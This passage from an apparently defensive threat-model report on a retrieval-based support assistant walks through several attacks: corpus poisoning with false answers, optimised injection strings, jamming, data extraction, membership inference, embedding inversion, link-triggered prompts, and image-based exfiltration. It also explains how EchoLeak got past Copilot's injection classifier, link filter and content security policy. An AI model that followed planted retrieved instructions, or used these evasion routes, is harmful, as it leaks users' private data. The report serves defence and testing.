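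Each text had two parts. One made the text similar to the question, so that the retriever would return it. The other supported the false answer well enough that a model given only this text would repeat it. Zou and colleagues wrote the parts separately because the two aims can conflict.

The attack planted five texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones and produced the false answer to 97% of the questions. The collection's size gave almost no protection because the retriever returns only the few texts closest to the question.

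The experiment assumed that the first condition was met. Zou and colleagues defend this by citing an earlier study, which estimated that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Allowing five planted texts is also generous to the attacker when the retriever returns only five passages, since the planted texts can displace every genuine one. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports a 58% success rate for the same method with a single planted text and LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also allows only one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. One post is a more realistic assumption for a company forum, where a moderator might notice five posts with the same wrong retention period.

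### Two tests of the retrieval stage

PoisonedRAG planted false statements rather than instructions. Research on planted instructions has often skipped retrieval and put the malicious text straight into the prompt. Two papers from 2026 criticize this approach, but their conclusions seem opposite at first.

Chang and colleagues argue that injection works in realistic retrieval systems. They used 11 public test collections with between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, took 100 questions for each collection, and planted one text per question. Each text told the model to answer "Yes" whatever the user asked. They checked whether the planted text was among the five passages the retriever returned.

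The retriever never returned the plain instruction in any of the collections. This is unsurprising, because a command to answer "Yes" has little in common with a question about tax or medicine. A program then searched by trial and error for a string of about ten tokens to put in front of the instruction, keeping the candidates that brought the text's embedding closest to the question's. With this addition, the retriever returned the planted text almost every time in most of the collections, and usually more than 80% of the time in the two hardest. The search cost as little as 21 cents per question.

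The attack's success depended more on how well the genuine documents covered a question than on how many documents there were. In the largest collection, the fifth-closest genuine passage had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. A planted post about deleted backups would therefore be less likely to succeed if the example company's manual covered them on several pages. A post about an obscure error message that the manual never mentions would be much more likely to succeed.

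The attacker also needs to know, or guess, which embedding model the system uses. Strings made for one small model worked 10% of the time on an OpenAI model, but strings made for the OpenAI model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. Guessing the user's exact words matters less, because rewording the questions reduced retrieval by less than 10% in most collections, and preparing for several wordings at once restored it.

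The same paper shows how little retrieval alone guarantees. In one experiment, assistants running GPT-4o answered common questions about an employee's emails, and each question had one planted email. The retriever returned the optimised emails at least 98% of the time. What happened next depended on what the email asked for:

- The assistant sent a phishing link to all the employee's contacts in 92% to 98% of runs.
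- It gave the attacker's fixed answer in 2% to 16%.
- It ran malicious code in 2% to 4% when a single agent did all the work, but in 72% to 80% when several agents shared it.

Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted it because it came from a teammate, and never saw the email that led to it.

By contrast, *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that tests without retrieval exaggerate the danger. The paper studies sellers who add text to a product's description so that a shopping assistant will recommend it. In its test system, built on Amazon search data, a retriever picked ten products and a second model, the reranker, read and re-sorted them. The top five went to a language model, which recommended three. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did both the reranking and the recommending.

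The study tested seven attacks on 200 queries for each of two retrievers, one that matches keywords and one that compares embeddings. Every attacked product was already among the ten candidates, but without the attack the reranker placed it sixth or tenth, too low to reach the final model. The table gives the results for products in tenth place, averaged over the two retrievers.

| Attack | Success if retrieval is assumed | Success in the full system |
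|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction to override the task | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| Text that another model refined by trial and error | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| Persuasive text in the form of a review | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| Persuasive text in the form of reasoning | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| Three attacks that compute strings from the model's internals | 1.3% to 2.3% | 0.8% to 2.0% |

The fixed instruction lost most, and its results with the keyword retriever show the multiplication at work. The altered description stayed among the ten retrieved products 50.5% of the time. The reranker passed on 31% of those, and the final model recommended 77% of what it received:

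0.505 × 0.31 × 0.77 ≈ 0.12

The 77% figure is a weak measure of obedience, because a model that recommended three of the five products at random would include any given one 60% of the time.

Yin and colleagues say that the attacks in the last row mostly fail before they reach the final model. But those attacks succeeded at most 2.5% of the time even when retrieval was assumed, so the retriever can't be the main reason they failed. The drop in the first row is better evidence for the paper's argument.

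The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that text close to the question does well at retrieval, while a stock instruction does badly because it has little to do with the question. The reasoning attack in Yin and colleagues' test repeated the user's query several times, and it did better in the full system than when retrieval was assumed. Retrieval is a barrier if the attacker hasn't prepared for it, but preparing takes little effort.

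Chang and colleagues didn't test their optimised strings against a reranker, which they acknowledge might weaken the attack. They also didn't test hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching and which Mu and colleagues describe as the mainstream approach. A reranker doesn't guarantee protection, though. When Yin and colleagues added theirs to a test with fixed candidates, it moved the attacked products up the list in all seven attacks, since a reranker built on a language model can be swayed by the attack text.

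The example assistant has neither a reranker nor hybrid search, so Chang and colleagues' results are the better guide. The company should assume that an attacker can, with some effort, get a post retrieved for a question the attacker chose in advance.

### Cleaning what users write

A company can make planted instructions less effective by cleaning text before indexing it. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested this with OpenRAG-Soc, a collection of 6,200 social-media-style pages. The instructions were in places that human readers rarely look, such as invisible passages, image descriptions and zero-width characters. They also ran tests on 2,350 real blogs, documentation pages and forums, and one of these tests used attacks adapted to be harder to stop.

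The comparison covers three defences. Sanitising removes hidden parts of a page and risky markup. Normalising removes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones. The third defence requires the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence and rewrite any sentence that lacks a citation. The figures are the share of questions for which the model followed the planted instruction.

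| Defence | Test collection | Real pages | Real pages, adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 22.7% | 28.9% |
| Normalising only | 21.3% | 19.1% | 22.2% |
| Sanitising only | 13.1% | 12.0% | 15.8% |
| All three | 4.7% | 4.3% | 5.4% |

The prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the retrieved text, but with no other defence in place, the model still followed them for about a quarter of the questions. This is a concern for the example company, whose only safeguard is a similar instruction.

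Sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and sanitising and normalising together reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. These drawbacks are very small, so the example company has no good reason to skip cleaning.

However, it mainly works on hidden text. Of the attacks that got through, 49% were plain commands in the visible part of the page, and the citation rule was the defence that helped most against those. None of the three defences would remove a visible sentence that gives the wrong retention period, and a model can cite a false post as easily as a true one.

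A filter that looks for suspicious text could catch some visible commands. Yin and colleagues found that three ready-made filters each missed most of their attacks, while one they trained on examples from 104 queries caught nearly all of them. But when one document in ten was an attack, about 29% of the trained filter's alarms were false. That share would be far higher on a real forum, where attacks are rarer. If a filter wrongly flags 3% of clean posts and one post in a thousand is planted, moderators will get about 30 false alarms for each real one.

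### How often current models obey

Most of the models in these experiments were old or small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones are much harder to fool. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack on the Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that by the summer of 2026, the success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. The attacks may have changed between the tests, so the figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 aren't strictly comparable. No attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where it operated a web browser.

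*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, according to figures OpenAI published in October 2026. Planted documents are indirect injections, and about one indirect injection in 35 succeeded.

The choice of model still makes a large difference. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the results of a public contest in November 2026 in which thousands of people attacked 26 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan also uses its contests to collect other kinds of attack, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well each model resists prompt injection. Even so, a company that picks a cheap model for its documentation assistant shouldn't assume that the model resists injection as well as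 the leading ones.

A very low score may also reflect an easy test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used tests, and described a model OpenAI had trained to find better attacks. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one on which any attack works against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in such a result, but its claim illustrates that a score of zero covers only the attacks tested.

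Attack success rates for one use of a model don't carry over to another. In February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 compared by VentureBeat, all 200 attacks failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards. Safeguards can matter as much as the model. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 in a browser from 8.0% to 1.4%.

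None of these figures comes from an assistant that reads forum posts and answers questions about a manual. Until a team has tested its own assistant, it could assume that a planted instruction succeeds 3% of the time against a leading model, which is close to OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol, and more often against a small or older model. It should replace that estimate as soon as it has its own test results. Attackers who can keep trying will have a higher overall chance of success than the rate for a single attempt.

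### False answers and blocked answers

The rates for current models measure how often a model follows an instruction it should have ignored. A post claiming that the company keeps deleted backups for 90 days contains no instruction. A model that repeats the claim is answering from the retrieved passages, as the developer wanted, so training a model to resist injection may not help at all. Zou and colleagues similarly argue that filters can spot planted instructions fairly reliably, but that a false statement contains no command for them to find.

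False statements are also easier to get retrieved than unrelated instructions. Chang and colleagues needed an optimised string because their instruction was unrelated to the user's question. A false post about backups is already relevant to a question about backups, and an attacker can write it in the words a customer would use.

The main obstacle for an attacker is that other retrieved passages may contradict the planted one. If the retriever also returns the manual page with the 30-day figure, the model has to choose between them. A careful model might prefer the manual, mention both figures, or follow the forum post because it seems more recent. PoisonedRAG's 97% success rate doesn't show how a current model would choose, because its five planted texts could crowd out any passage that disagreed, and the models it tested are now out of date. How often a current model prefers a customer's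 post to an official page is probably the most important unknown for the example company. If the manual doesn't cover the topic, the model will probably repeat the post, because there is no official page to contradict it.

An attacker can also try to stop the assistant from answering. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) calls this jamming, and shows that a single "blocker" document can make a RAG system refuse a particular question. In one version, a program repeatedly queries the system and uses the responses to improve the document, without access to the system's internals. Anonymous visitors can query the example assistant as often as they like, so they could collect the same feedback.

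The paper found that resistance to jamming is a separate property that existing safety measures don't capture, so a good score for resisting injection is weak evidence of resistance to jamming. The optimised documents were easy to detect, though, and each one blocked a particular question and its paraphrases. When the paper appeared, it was not known whether an attacker could write a natural-looking blocker document without explicit instructions, or one that blocks a whole class of questions.

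Jamming usually does less harm than a false answer because the user notices it. A customer who gets a refusal can open the manual or write to support, but one who reads a false "90 days" has no reason to look further. Jamming would be more serious if it blocked the page on how to revoke a stolen access key.

### Forum posts, tickets and wiki pages

The example assistant's three sources differ mainly in who can get text into them and who will later see it.

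| Source | Getting text into the index | Whose questions can retrieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | Any customer can do it, unless a moderator steps in before the next indexing run | Everyone's |
| Support tickets | Anyone can do it through the ticket tool, with no public page for a moderator to notice | Everyone's, because the service account reads all tickets |
| Wiki pages | Only staff can do it directly, but an outsider's text may arrive when staff copy it in | Everyone's, for the same reason |

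Support tickets may be a better route for an attacker than forum posts, because other customers can correct or report a false post, while hardly anyone reads a closed ticket. The company could largely prevent this with a permission filter that limits each ticket to its author and the support staff. The wiki is the hardest place for outsiders to plant text, but a model may give more weight to something written like an internal policy.

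The attacker can get a forum post retrieved without knowing the embedding model. The assistant shows links to its sources, so the attacker can post something, wait for the next indexing run, ask the question and see whether the post is listed. If it isn't, they can edit the post and try again, which is slow but requires almost no skill.

The attacker's aim makes more difference to the overall chance than the choice of source. Suppose a forum post enters the index with probability 0.95 and the retriever returns it with probability 0.9. If it contains an instruction and the model obeys 3% of the time, the attack works on

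0.95 × 0.9 × 0.03 ≈ 2.6%

of the questions. If it contains a false answer on a subject that the manual doesn't cover, and the model repeats it 80% of the time, the figure is

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 68%

The 80% is a guess, but if the true figure were 40%, the result would still be 34%. The team should therefore score planted instructions and planted false answers separately, even when they come from the same customer through the same forum. Retrieved documents that carry false answers belong near the top of the threat ranking. The case for ranking planted instructions as highly depends more on what a model that obeys them can access and whether it can send data out.

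### A test that would settle the score

The example company can measure all three conditions on a private copy of its assistant in a few days. The tester should have only a customer's access, which is a forum account and the public website. The tester should choose questions that customers really ask, some that the manual answers well and some that it doesn't. For each question, the tester writes one post with a harmless instruction, one with a false answer and one meant to stop the assistant from answering, and submits them through the ordinary forum.

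After the next indexing run, the team asks each question in several wordings and records whether the planted post is in the index, whether the retriever returned it, whether it got into the final prompt, and whether the answer changed. It also asks them without the planted posts. Chang and colleagues left out questions that the clean system already answered as the attacker wanted. The company should do the same, or it will count the model's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

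The team can use the results for each stage to decide where to intervene. If the retriever returns nearly every planted post but the model almost always follows the manual instead, the company should always include the manual's pages in the prompt. If the model repeats whatever is in the prompt, the company may have to keep forum posts out of answers about backups, billing and security.

The number of trials limits what the team can conclude. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%. If nine succeed, it is probably between 1.5% and 5.5%. The attempts should use many different posts, because asking about one post 300 times mostly measures how effective that post is.

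The team should also record how much access, skill and money each successful attack took. If the tester can get a false answer in front of customers with one plainly worded post, that cell should score 5. It should score lower if the attack needs an optimised string, knowledge of the embedding model and a week of failed attempts. The team must repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the retriever, because either change can affect the result a lot.

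## How much the assistant reveals to those who query it or read its index

Suppose an anonymous visitor asks the example assistant whether any bank has had trouble restoring a backup. The retriever uses the shared service account, so it adds a bank's support ticket to the prompt, even though the visitor hasn't tried to trick the assistant. Only a system instruction now protects the ticket, and Arzanipour and colleagues report that telling a model not to reproduce its sources is only marginally effective.

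This is an ordinary access-control mistake with a standard fix. The threat model also has to cover what people can still learn after the company applies that fix.

### Filtering by the asker's permissions

Let *D* be the corpus and *D_u* the documents that user *u* may open. For a query *q*, a filter changes what the retriever computes from *R*(*q*, *D*) to *R*(*q*, *D_u*). If the bank's ticket is not in *D_u*, the prompt and the range of answers the model might give are the same whether or not the ticket exists, so the visitor can't even learn that it exists.

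The retriever has to remove passages the visitor isn't allowed to see before it ranks the rest. Suppose it instead picks the five closest passages from everything and then drops the forbidden ones. If four of the five are restricted tickets, the visitor gets an answer based on a single passage. When the manual covers the question well, such a thin answer suggests that restricted material matched the question better.

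The filter may also check outdated permissions, because an index usually holds a copy of each document's permissions from the last indexing run. If someone restricts a wiki page at 9 a.m. and the indexer runs at midnight, people who lost access can still retrieve the page through the assistant for fifteen hours. The same problem can occur when an employee changes departments and the application reads group memberships from a session that began before the move. The company can use the index's copy to narrow the search, then check the user's access to the few selected passages with the source system before adding them to the prompt.

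Cached answers bypass the retriever and therefore its permission filter, so an employee's answer about deleted backups could reach an anonymous visitor. The simplest fix is to cache only answers drawn entirely from public passages. A separate cache for each set of permissions also works, but fewer questions will match a stored answer. Either way, the system should remove an answer from the cache when one of its sources changes or becomes restricted.

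A filter enforces permissions as they are, including any set by mistake. A salary sheet that every employee can open does little harm while nobody knows where it is, but an assistant will find it for the first person who asks about pay. *RovoBlast* (2026), an account by the security company Varonis of a flaw in another assistant, advises keeping legal, HR and finance material entirely out of an assistant's reach.

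### Getting the assistant to repeat its sources

Without a filter, an attacker can try to copy the corpus through the chat window. Arzanipour and colleagues describe the usual attack query as a sum, *q* = *q_i* + *q_c*, where *q_i* is about the subject the attacker wants, so that the retriever fetches the right passages, and *q_c* is a command to reproduce them. The attack succeeds if a sensitive piece of text appears in the answer.

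In early experiments on models such as GPT-3.5 and the first versions of Llama, asking the model to repeat its context was often enough to extract it. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compares six later attacks under the same conditions, using medical consultations, emails from the energy company Enron, Harry Potter text and a Pokémon encyclopedia. For three of the attacks, the table shows the share of retrieved passages that were new rather than repeats. The defence in the last column discards passages that are not similar enough to the query.

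| Attack | No defence | Minimum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Strings computed to reach unexplored parts of the corpus | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| Queries that build on text already extracted | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| Ordinary-looking questions on changing topics | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The computed strings covered the corpus fastest, but they resembled nothing in it, so the similarity threshold removed much of what they retrieved. They also worked well only when the attacker used the same embedding model as the target. The ordinary-looking questions had neither weakness.

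Those questions also got past a defence in which a second model reads each query and rejects suspicious ones. The defence blocked most of the other attacks, which contained a command to copy text. Questions about failed restores, then about failed logins, contain no such command. The attacker gets a paraphrase instead of the exact words, but a paraphrase of a bank's ticket would still reveal most of what the bank wants to keep private.

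The strongest model in the benchmark was GPT-4o, so the benchmark's leak rates are a poor guide to current models. More capable models don't necessarily leak less. GPT-4o leaked more than the small open models when an attack included a command to copy, which Qi and colleagues attribute to its being better at following instructions.

### Finding out whether a document exists

An attacker may want to know only whether a document is in the corpus. Finding this out is called membership inference. Arzanipour and colleagues formally define it as a coin-toss game in which an adversary tries to guess better than chance. In practice, the attacker starts with a copy of the document and writes questions tailored to it.

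Gao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *DCMI*, needed two questions. Suppose the attacker has a ticket that mentions a long outage. The first question quotes the ticket and asks whether it is right, yes or no. The second is the same except that a few words, about 6%, have become their opposites, so the outage is now short. If the ticket is in the prompt, the model should answer yes and then no. If the retriever found only similar tickets, the model tends to give the same answer twice. Writing *f* = 1 for yes and *f* = 0 for no, the attacker concludes that the document is present if

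*f*(*q*) − *f*(*q′*) = 1

The attack's best result was an AUC of 97.4%, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random document from the corpus than to a random one from outside. Guessing would give 50%. But that attacker could see the probabilities behind the model's answers and already had a sample of the corpus. With only the text of the answers, as on a public website, the attack was right 62% of the time on Dify and 74% on MaxKB, both commercial-grade platforms, compared with 50% for guessing.

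Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, do much better from answers alone. Their program writes five detailed questions about different parts of the document and puts a short summary of it in front of each, which helps the retriever find it. A small language model then checks whether the document supports anything in each answer. The score is

(1/5) × Σ (*e_i* − *r_i*)

where *e_i* is 1 if the document supports at least one sentence of answer *i*, and *r_i* is 1 if the assistant says it doesn't know. Four supported answers and one "I don't know" give (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

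The attack's AUC ranged from 0.757 to 0.991 across three collections of scientific documents and four small open models. It fell to about 0.5 with retrieval switched off, so the signal comes from the retrieved document, not the summary. Asking five questions cost the attacker about 0.02 cents.

These figures come from tests in which half the candidate documents were in the corpus. In the best case, the attack found 91% of the documents that were present and wrongly flagged 1% of those that were absent. If an attacker checks 1,000 candidates and only 10 are present, the attack will flag about nine of them correctly and about ten absent documents wrongly, so about half of its flags will be wrong. A flag is more reliable when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that a particular document is present.

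Detection did not work well. A filter based on GPT-4 caught 6% of the attack's questions on two of the collections and 26% on the third. Another detector caught 99% on the third collection but also flagged 88% of ordinary questions.

Evidence on rewording the user's question before retrieval as a defense is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it cut the AUC of their own attack from 0.75 to 0.56, but it made little difference when Nguyen and colleagues tested the same attack with a different model and different documents. Gao and colleagues had more success reducing the retrieved passages to bare statements of how things are related, which brought the attack close to guessing. However, Qi and colleagues found that extraction attacks recovered more private information per word from a corpus stored in that form.

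Both experiments let the attacker query the whole corpus. If a filter in front of the retriever correctly excluded documents the attacker lacked permission to read, the attacker could only guess about them with either attack.

### Differential privacy and its price

A company might still want its answers to draw on documents that the asker may not open. A customer with an obscure error could benefit from another customer's ticket, for example, as long as the answer didn't give that customer away. Differential privacy offers a formal version of this promise. If *D* and *D′* differ by one document, then for any set *S* of possible outputs, a differentially private system *M* satisfies

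Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The number *ε* is the privacy budget, and *δ* is a small allowance for failure. With *ε* = 1, adding a ticket can make an answer at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. With *ε* = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is weak.

Arzanipour and colleagues propose adding random noise to each document's similarity score before the retriever picks the best *k*. But *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) raises a problem for this design. The system can never display a ticket that is missing from the corpus, so under the differential privacy inequality, the probability of displaying that ticket when it is present can be at most *δ*, however large *ε* is. Zhang applies this argument to assistants that show their sources, as the example assistant does. It applies equally to a retriever that passes genuine documents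 to the model, because the retriever could almost never return the ticket that answers the question.

Working systems protect privacy at the model's output. One kind splits the retrieved documents into groups, has the model propose the next token from each group separately, and chooses the token by majority vote with random noise added. Each document belongs to one group, so it can change only one vote. This works well for facts that many documents share, but it suppresses a fix that appears in only one ticket, even though that fix may be what the customer needs.

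Under the basic rule, privacy budgets also add up across answers, so 100 answers at *ε* = 10 each have a combined guarantee of only *ε* = 1,000. *Private-RAG* (2025) reports that a straightforward approach may need a budget that large to remain useful, and proposes giving each document its own budget. The system stops retrieving a document once its budget is used up, so a company's help desk would lose its most useful tickets first. One of the published settings Zhang lists for this approach is a total of *ε* = 10, which covers one use of each document.

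A third approach uses the whole privacy budget once, to generate an artificial corpus that imitates the real one. The assistant can then answer any number of questions from the artificial corpus, but it can't recover details lost in the imitation, which seem likely to include exact commands and version numbers.

Even for a single answer, the benefit can be small. In *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a small Llama model scored 55.12 on a question-answering test with no retrieval and 56.92 with private retrieval at *ε* = 5. These guarantees apply to each document separately, so if a customer has filed 20 tickets, a budget of *ε* = 10 per ticket guarantees only *ε* = 200 for the customer.

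The example company would do better to have a support agent rewrite the useful ticket as a public article without the customer's details. Differential privacy would better suit a hospital that wants to answer questions about patterns across thousands of records.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Someone who can copy the example assistant's index can read the passages without querying the assistant, because the index stores them with their embeddings. Embedding inversion, which reconstructs text from embeddings alone, matters when an attacker can get the embeddings but not the text. A company may send only embeddings to an outside database, or delete a ticket but forget to delete its embedding.

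*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested vec2text, the best-known method for recovering text from embeddings, on commercial embedding models. The attacker first runs millions of public texts through the same embedding model and trains a program to guess a text from its embedding. A second program embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding and revises the guess, up to five times in this test. For the OpenAI model, training took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. The table shows how often the attack recovered the whole text, ignoring capitalization.

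| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Many of the failed reconstructions were still close to the original in meaning. The rate may be higher for health because many people ask about symptoms in the same words. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, which are often the sensitive part of a ticket. The original 2023 experiment recovered 92% of short texts exactly in its most favourable setting, but the two tests differ too much to show a trend.

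All the texts were 60 to 80 characters long. A passage from a ticket may be a few hundred words long, so the results don't show that an attacker could rebuild one. The results are more worrying for users' questions, which are often about as short as the texts tested. If the company caches answers and matches new questions to old ones by similarity, it stores an embedding of every question, and anyone who steals the cache may be able to read many of the questions.

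Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs no training or leaked examples, only the ability to query the victim's embedding model. Anyone with an account can query a commercial model. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) names added noise as the common defence, though noise strong enough to hide a text also makes it harder to find. Multiplying every embedding by a secret number doesn't help, because the attacker can rescale the embeddings to length 1. The safest policy is to guard embeddings as carefully as the text they came from.

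### Questions the user did not write

A permission filter assumes that the person who is logged in wrote the question. Two flaws disclosed in August 2026 broke that assumption.

The RovoBlast vulnerability affected Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian that searches a customer's tickets, wiki and connected services such as Slack. An attacker could put a complete prompt in the address of a link to Rovo. When an employee clicked the link, the prompt went into the employee's own session with no warning or confirmation. Varonis emphasises that this did not bypass permissions, since Rovo found only what the employee was allowed to see. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the demonstration extracted a private API key, a kind of password for software, from the company wiki. Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*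 (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attack also looked like ordinary research in the logs, so a company reading them might not have noticed it.

CoSnitch was a vulnerability in the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that a link could normally fill in a prompt, but the user had to press Enter to run it. An undocumented addition to the address made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded, with access to whatever the user had connected, such as email and calendar. Microsoft learned of the problem in December 2025 and finished fixing it on 18 August. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Microsoft rated the severity 8.8 out of 10, and Varonis found no sign that criminals had used the vulnerability. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*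 describes SearchLeak, which also needed just one click.

In each case the attacker needed neither an account with the victim's company nor a document in its corpus. If the example company lets links fill in a question, a support agent who clicks on a malicious link will query the tickets for the attacker. The company should at least require the agent to press Enter before the question runs, though someone who has just clicked on a link that promises an answer will probably press it. Most companies can do without the feature or limit it to a fixed list of questions.

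### Questions that run up the bill

A hostile visitor may not want to learn anything. Each time the assistant uses a tool, the model usually has to read the whole prompt again, including everything the earlier tool calls brought back. If the first prompt has *a* tokens and each of *n* fetched pages adds *b* more, the model reads a total of

(*n* + 1) × *a* + *b* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of pages. Take invented but plausible prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. An ordinary question with 3,000 tokens in and 300 out costs 0.9 cents. A question that gets the assistant to fetch ten pages of 10,000 tokens each, writing 300 tokens at every step, costs about $1.20. One such question a minute would cost around $1,700 a day without tripping a limit on requests. Discounts for text that the model has read before would lower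 the bill but not remove the problem.

The company can limit the number of tool calls and the size of each fetched page, which reduces the most a single question can cost. It also needs the token limits and spending caps that OWASP calls for. An attacker can get around a per-visitor token limit by changing network addresses, but a cap on total spending works regardless of who is asking. However, when an attacker reaches that cap, the assistant stops working for everyone. The company can reduce the disruption by giving anonymous visitors a separate cap and switching them to an assistant without tools when the budget runs low.

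Spending limits slow down corpus copying, which takes a long series of questions, but they do little against the other attacks. Membership inference, for example, took only five questions, fewer than many honest customers ask.

### Public manuals and private tickets

Most of these disclosures matter little for an assistant that searches only a public manual and a public forum. Everyone knows that the manual is in the corpus, anyone who wants its text can read the website, and the system instructions are mostly advice on tone. A team building such an assistant should spend its time on poisoned documents and running costs instead.

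It fails when the existence of a document is itself a secret. Nguyen and colleagues give the examples of a patient's record, a contract and an internal compliance report. For a software company, examples include release notes for an unannounced product, a security advisory held until the patch is ready, and tickets from customers who want to keep their relationship with the company private. It also fails for material that the company may use but not republish, such as a licensed industry standard, because the text is valuable even though its presence is not secret.

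Even for these documents, the experiments may overstate what a stranger can do, because the attacker had the full text. Someone who only suspects that a bank has lost data has no ticket to base questions on, and neither paper tested how well an attacker could do by guessing the contents. The people to worry about are those who already have a copy, such as a former employee or the other party to a contract.

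Hidden instructions can also be more useful to an attacker than they seem. The CoSnitch researchers found the undocumented addition to the address by asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt by itself. Copilot explained which features Microsoft had disabled, and one of them still worked. The danger of such a detail depends on the software it describes. The example assistant's instructions reveal that it has no permission filter, but that information stops being useful once the company installs one.

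The company could also give anonymous visitors a separate index containing only the manual and the forum. A stale permission or a bug in the filter could not expose a ticket to them, because their index wouldn't contain any. Signed-in customers and staff would still need the filter, since each of them may open only some tickets.

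## What a fooled assistant can do through tool calls and rendered output

A permission filter can't keep customers' tickets out of the prompt when a support agent asks the question. If the prompt also contains a planted forum post and the model follows its instructions, whether those tickets leak depends on how text can leave the conversation. It can leave through the answer on the agent's screen or through the assistant's tools.

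Microsoft has repeatedly had to close these exits in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, and those repairs are some of the best public evidence of how well the approach works.

### How an image carries data out

A web address can carry a message. When a browser requests a page or a picture, it sends the site's server nearly everything in the address after the site's name, and the server usually logs it. Search engines receive search terms this way, in the address of the results page.

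An attacker can use the same mechanism to steal data. In the planted post, the attacker instructs the model to find private data in the prompt, such as a password that a customer pasted into a ticket, and to include it in the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the model writes that image into its answer, the support agent's browser requests the image, and the password is recorded in the server's log. The server doesn't need to return an image, so the agent may see a broken-image symbol or nothing at all.

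An image makes the attack zero-click, whereas an ordinary link sends the same data only if the user clicks it. Limiting URL length does little to help, because a password or security code takes up only a few characters.

One defence is to have ordinary code delete outside links and images from an answer before the page displays it. This code has to recognise every notation that the page would turn into a link or an image, and Markdown has several. Another defence is a content security policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser with each page. It can list the sites from which the browser may load images. The browser applies the list to the finished page, so it works whichever notation the model used. But the list doesn't stop a user from clicking on a link to another site, so a company needs the filter as well.

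An attacker can also get around the policy through an allowed site that fetches other pages on request. Many sites do this, for example to show a preview of a link. The attacker can have the model write an image address that makes the site fetch a second address, which belongs to the attacker and contains the stolen text. The browser contacts only the allowed site, so it can't block the second request, which that site's server makes.

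### EchoLeak

Copilot answers an employee's questions using internal websites and the employee's mailbox, files and chat history. Anyone who can email the employee can therefore put text where Copilot may retrieve it. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the research team Aim Labs used this to steal data from Copilot. The attacker had no account with the victim's company and never interacted with Copilot directly.

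Copilot had to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something else. Aim Labs made the email very long and introduced each part as a guide to a different everyday subject, such as taking leave or starting a new job. If Copilot split the email into passages, many possible questions would closely match at least one of them. Aim Labs didn't know how Copilot's retriever worked, but Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

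The planted instructions could then access everything in Copilot's prompt, including the earlier conversation and any documents Copilot had fetched for the question. The attack got past four safeguards and sent data out through an image in the answer.

| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for planted instructions | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
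| A filter that removes outside links and images | The answer used a Markdown notation that the filter didn't recognise |
| A content security policy | A Microsoft Teams service on the allowed list fetched the attacker's address |
| References to the sources of an answer | The email asked its recipient not to refer to it |

Before finding the Teams service, the researchers had already got data out through SharePoint, another allowed site. That route worked only if the victim accepted an invitation, so they kept searching the allowed sites until they found one that required no action from the victim.

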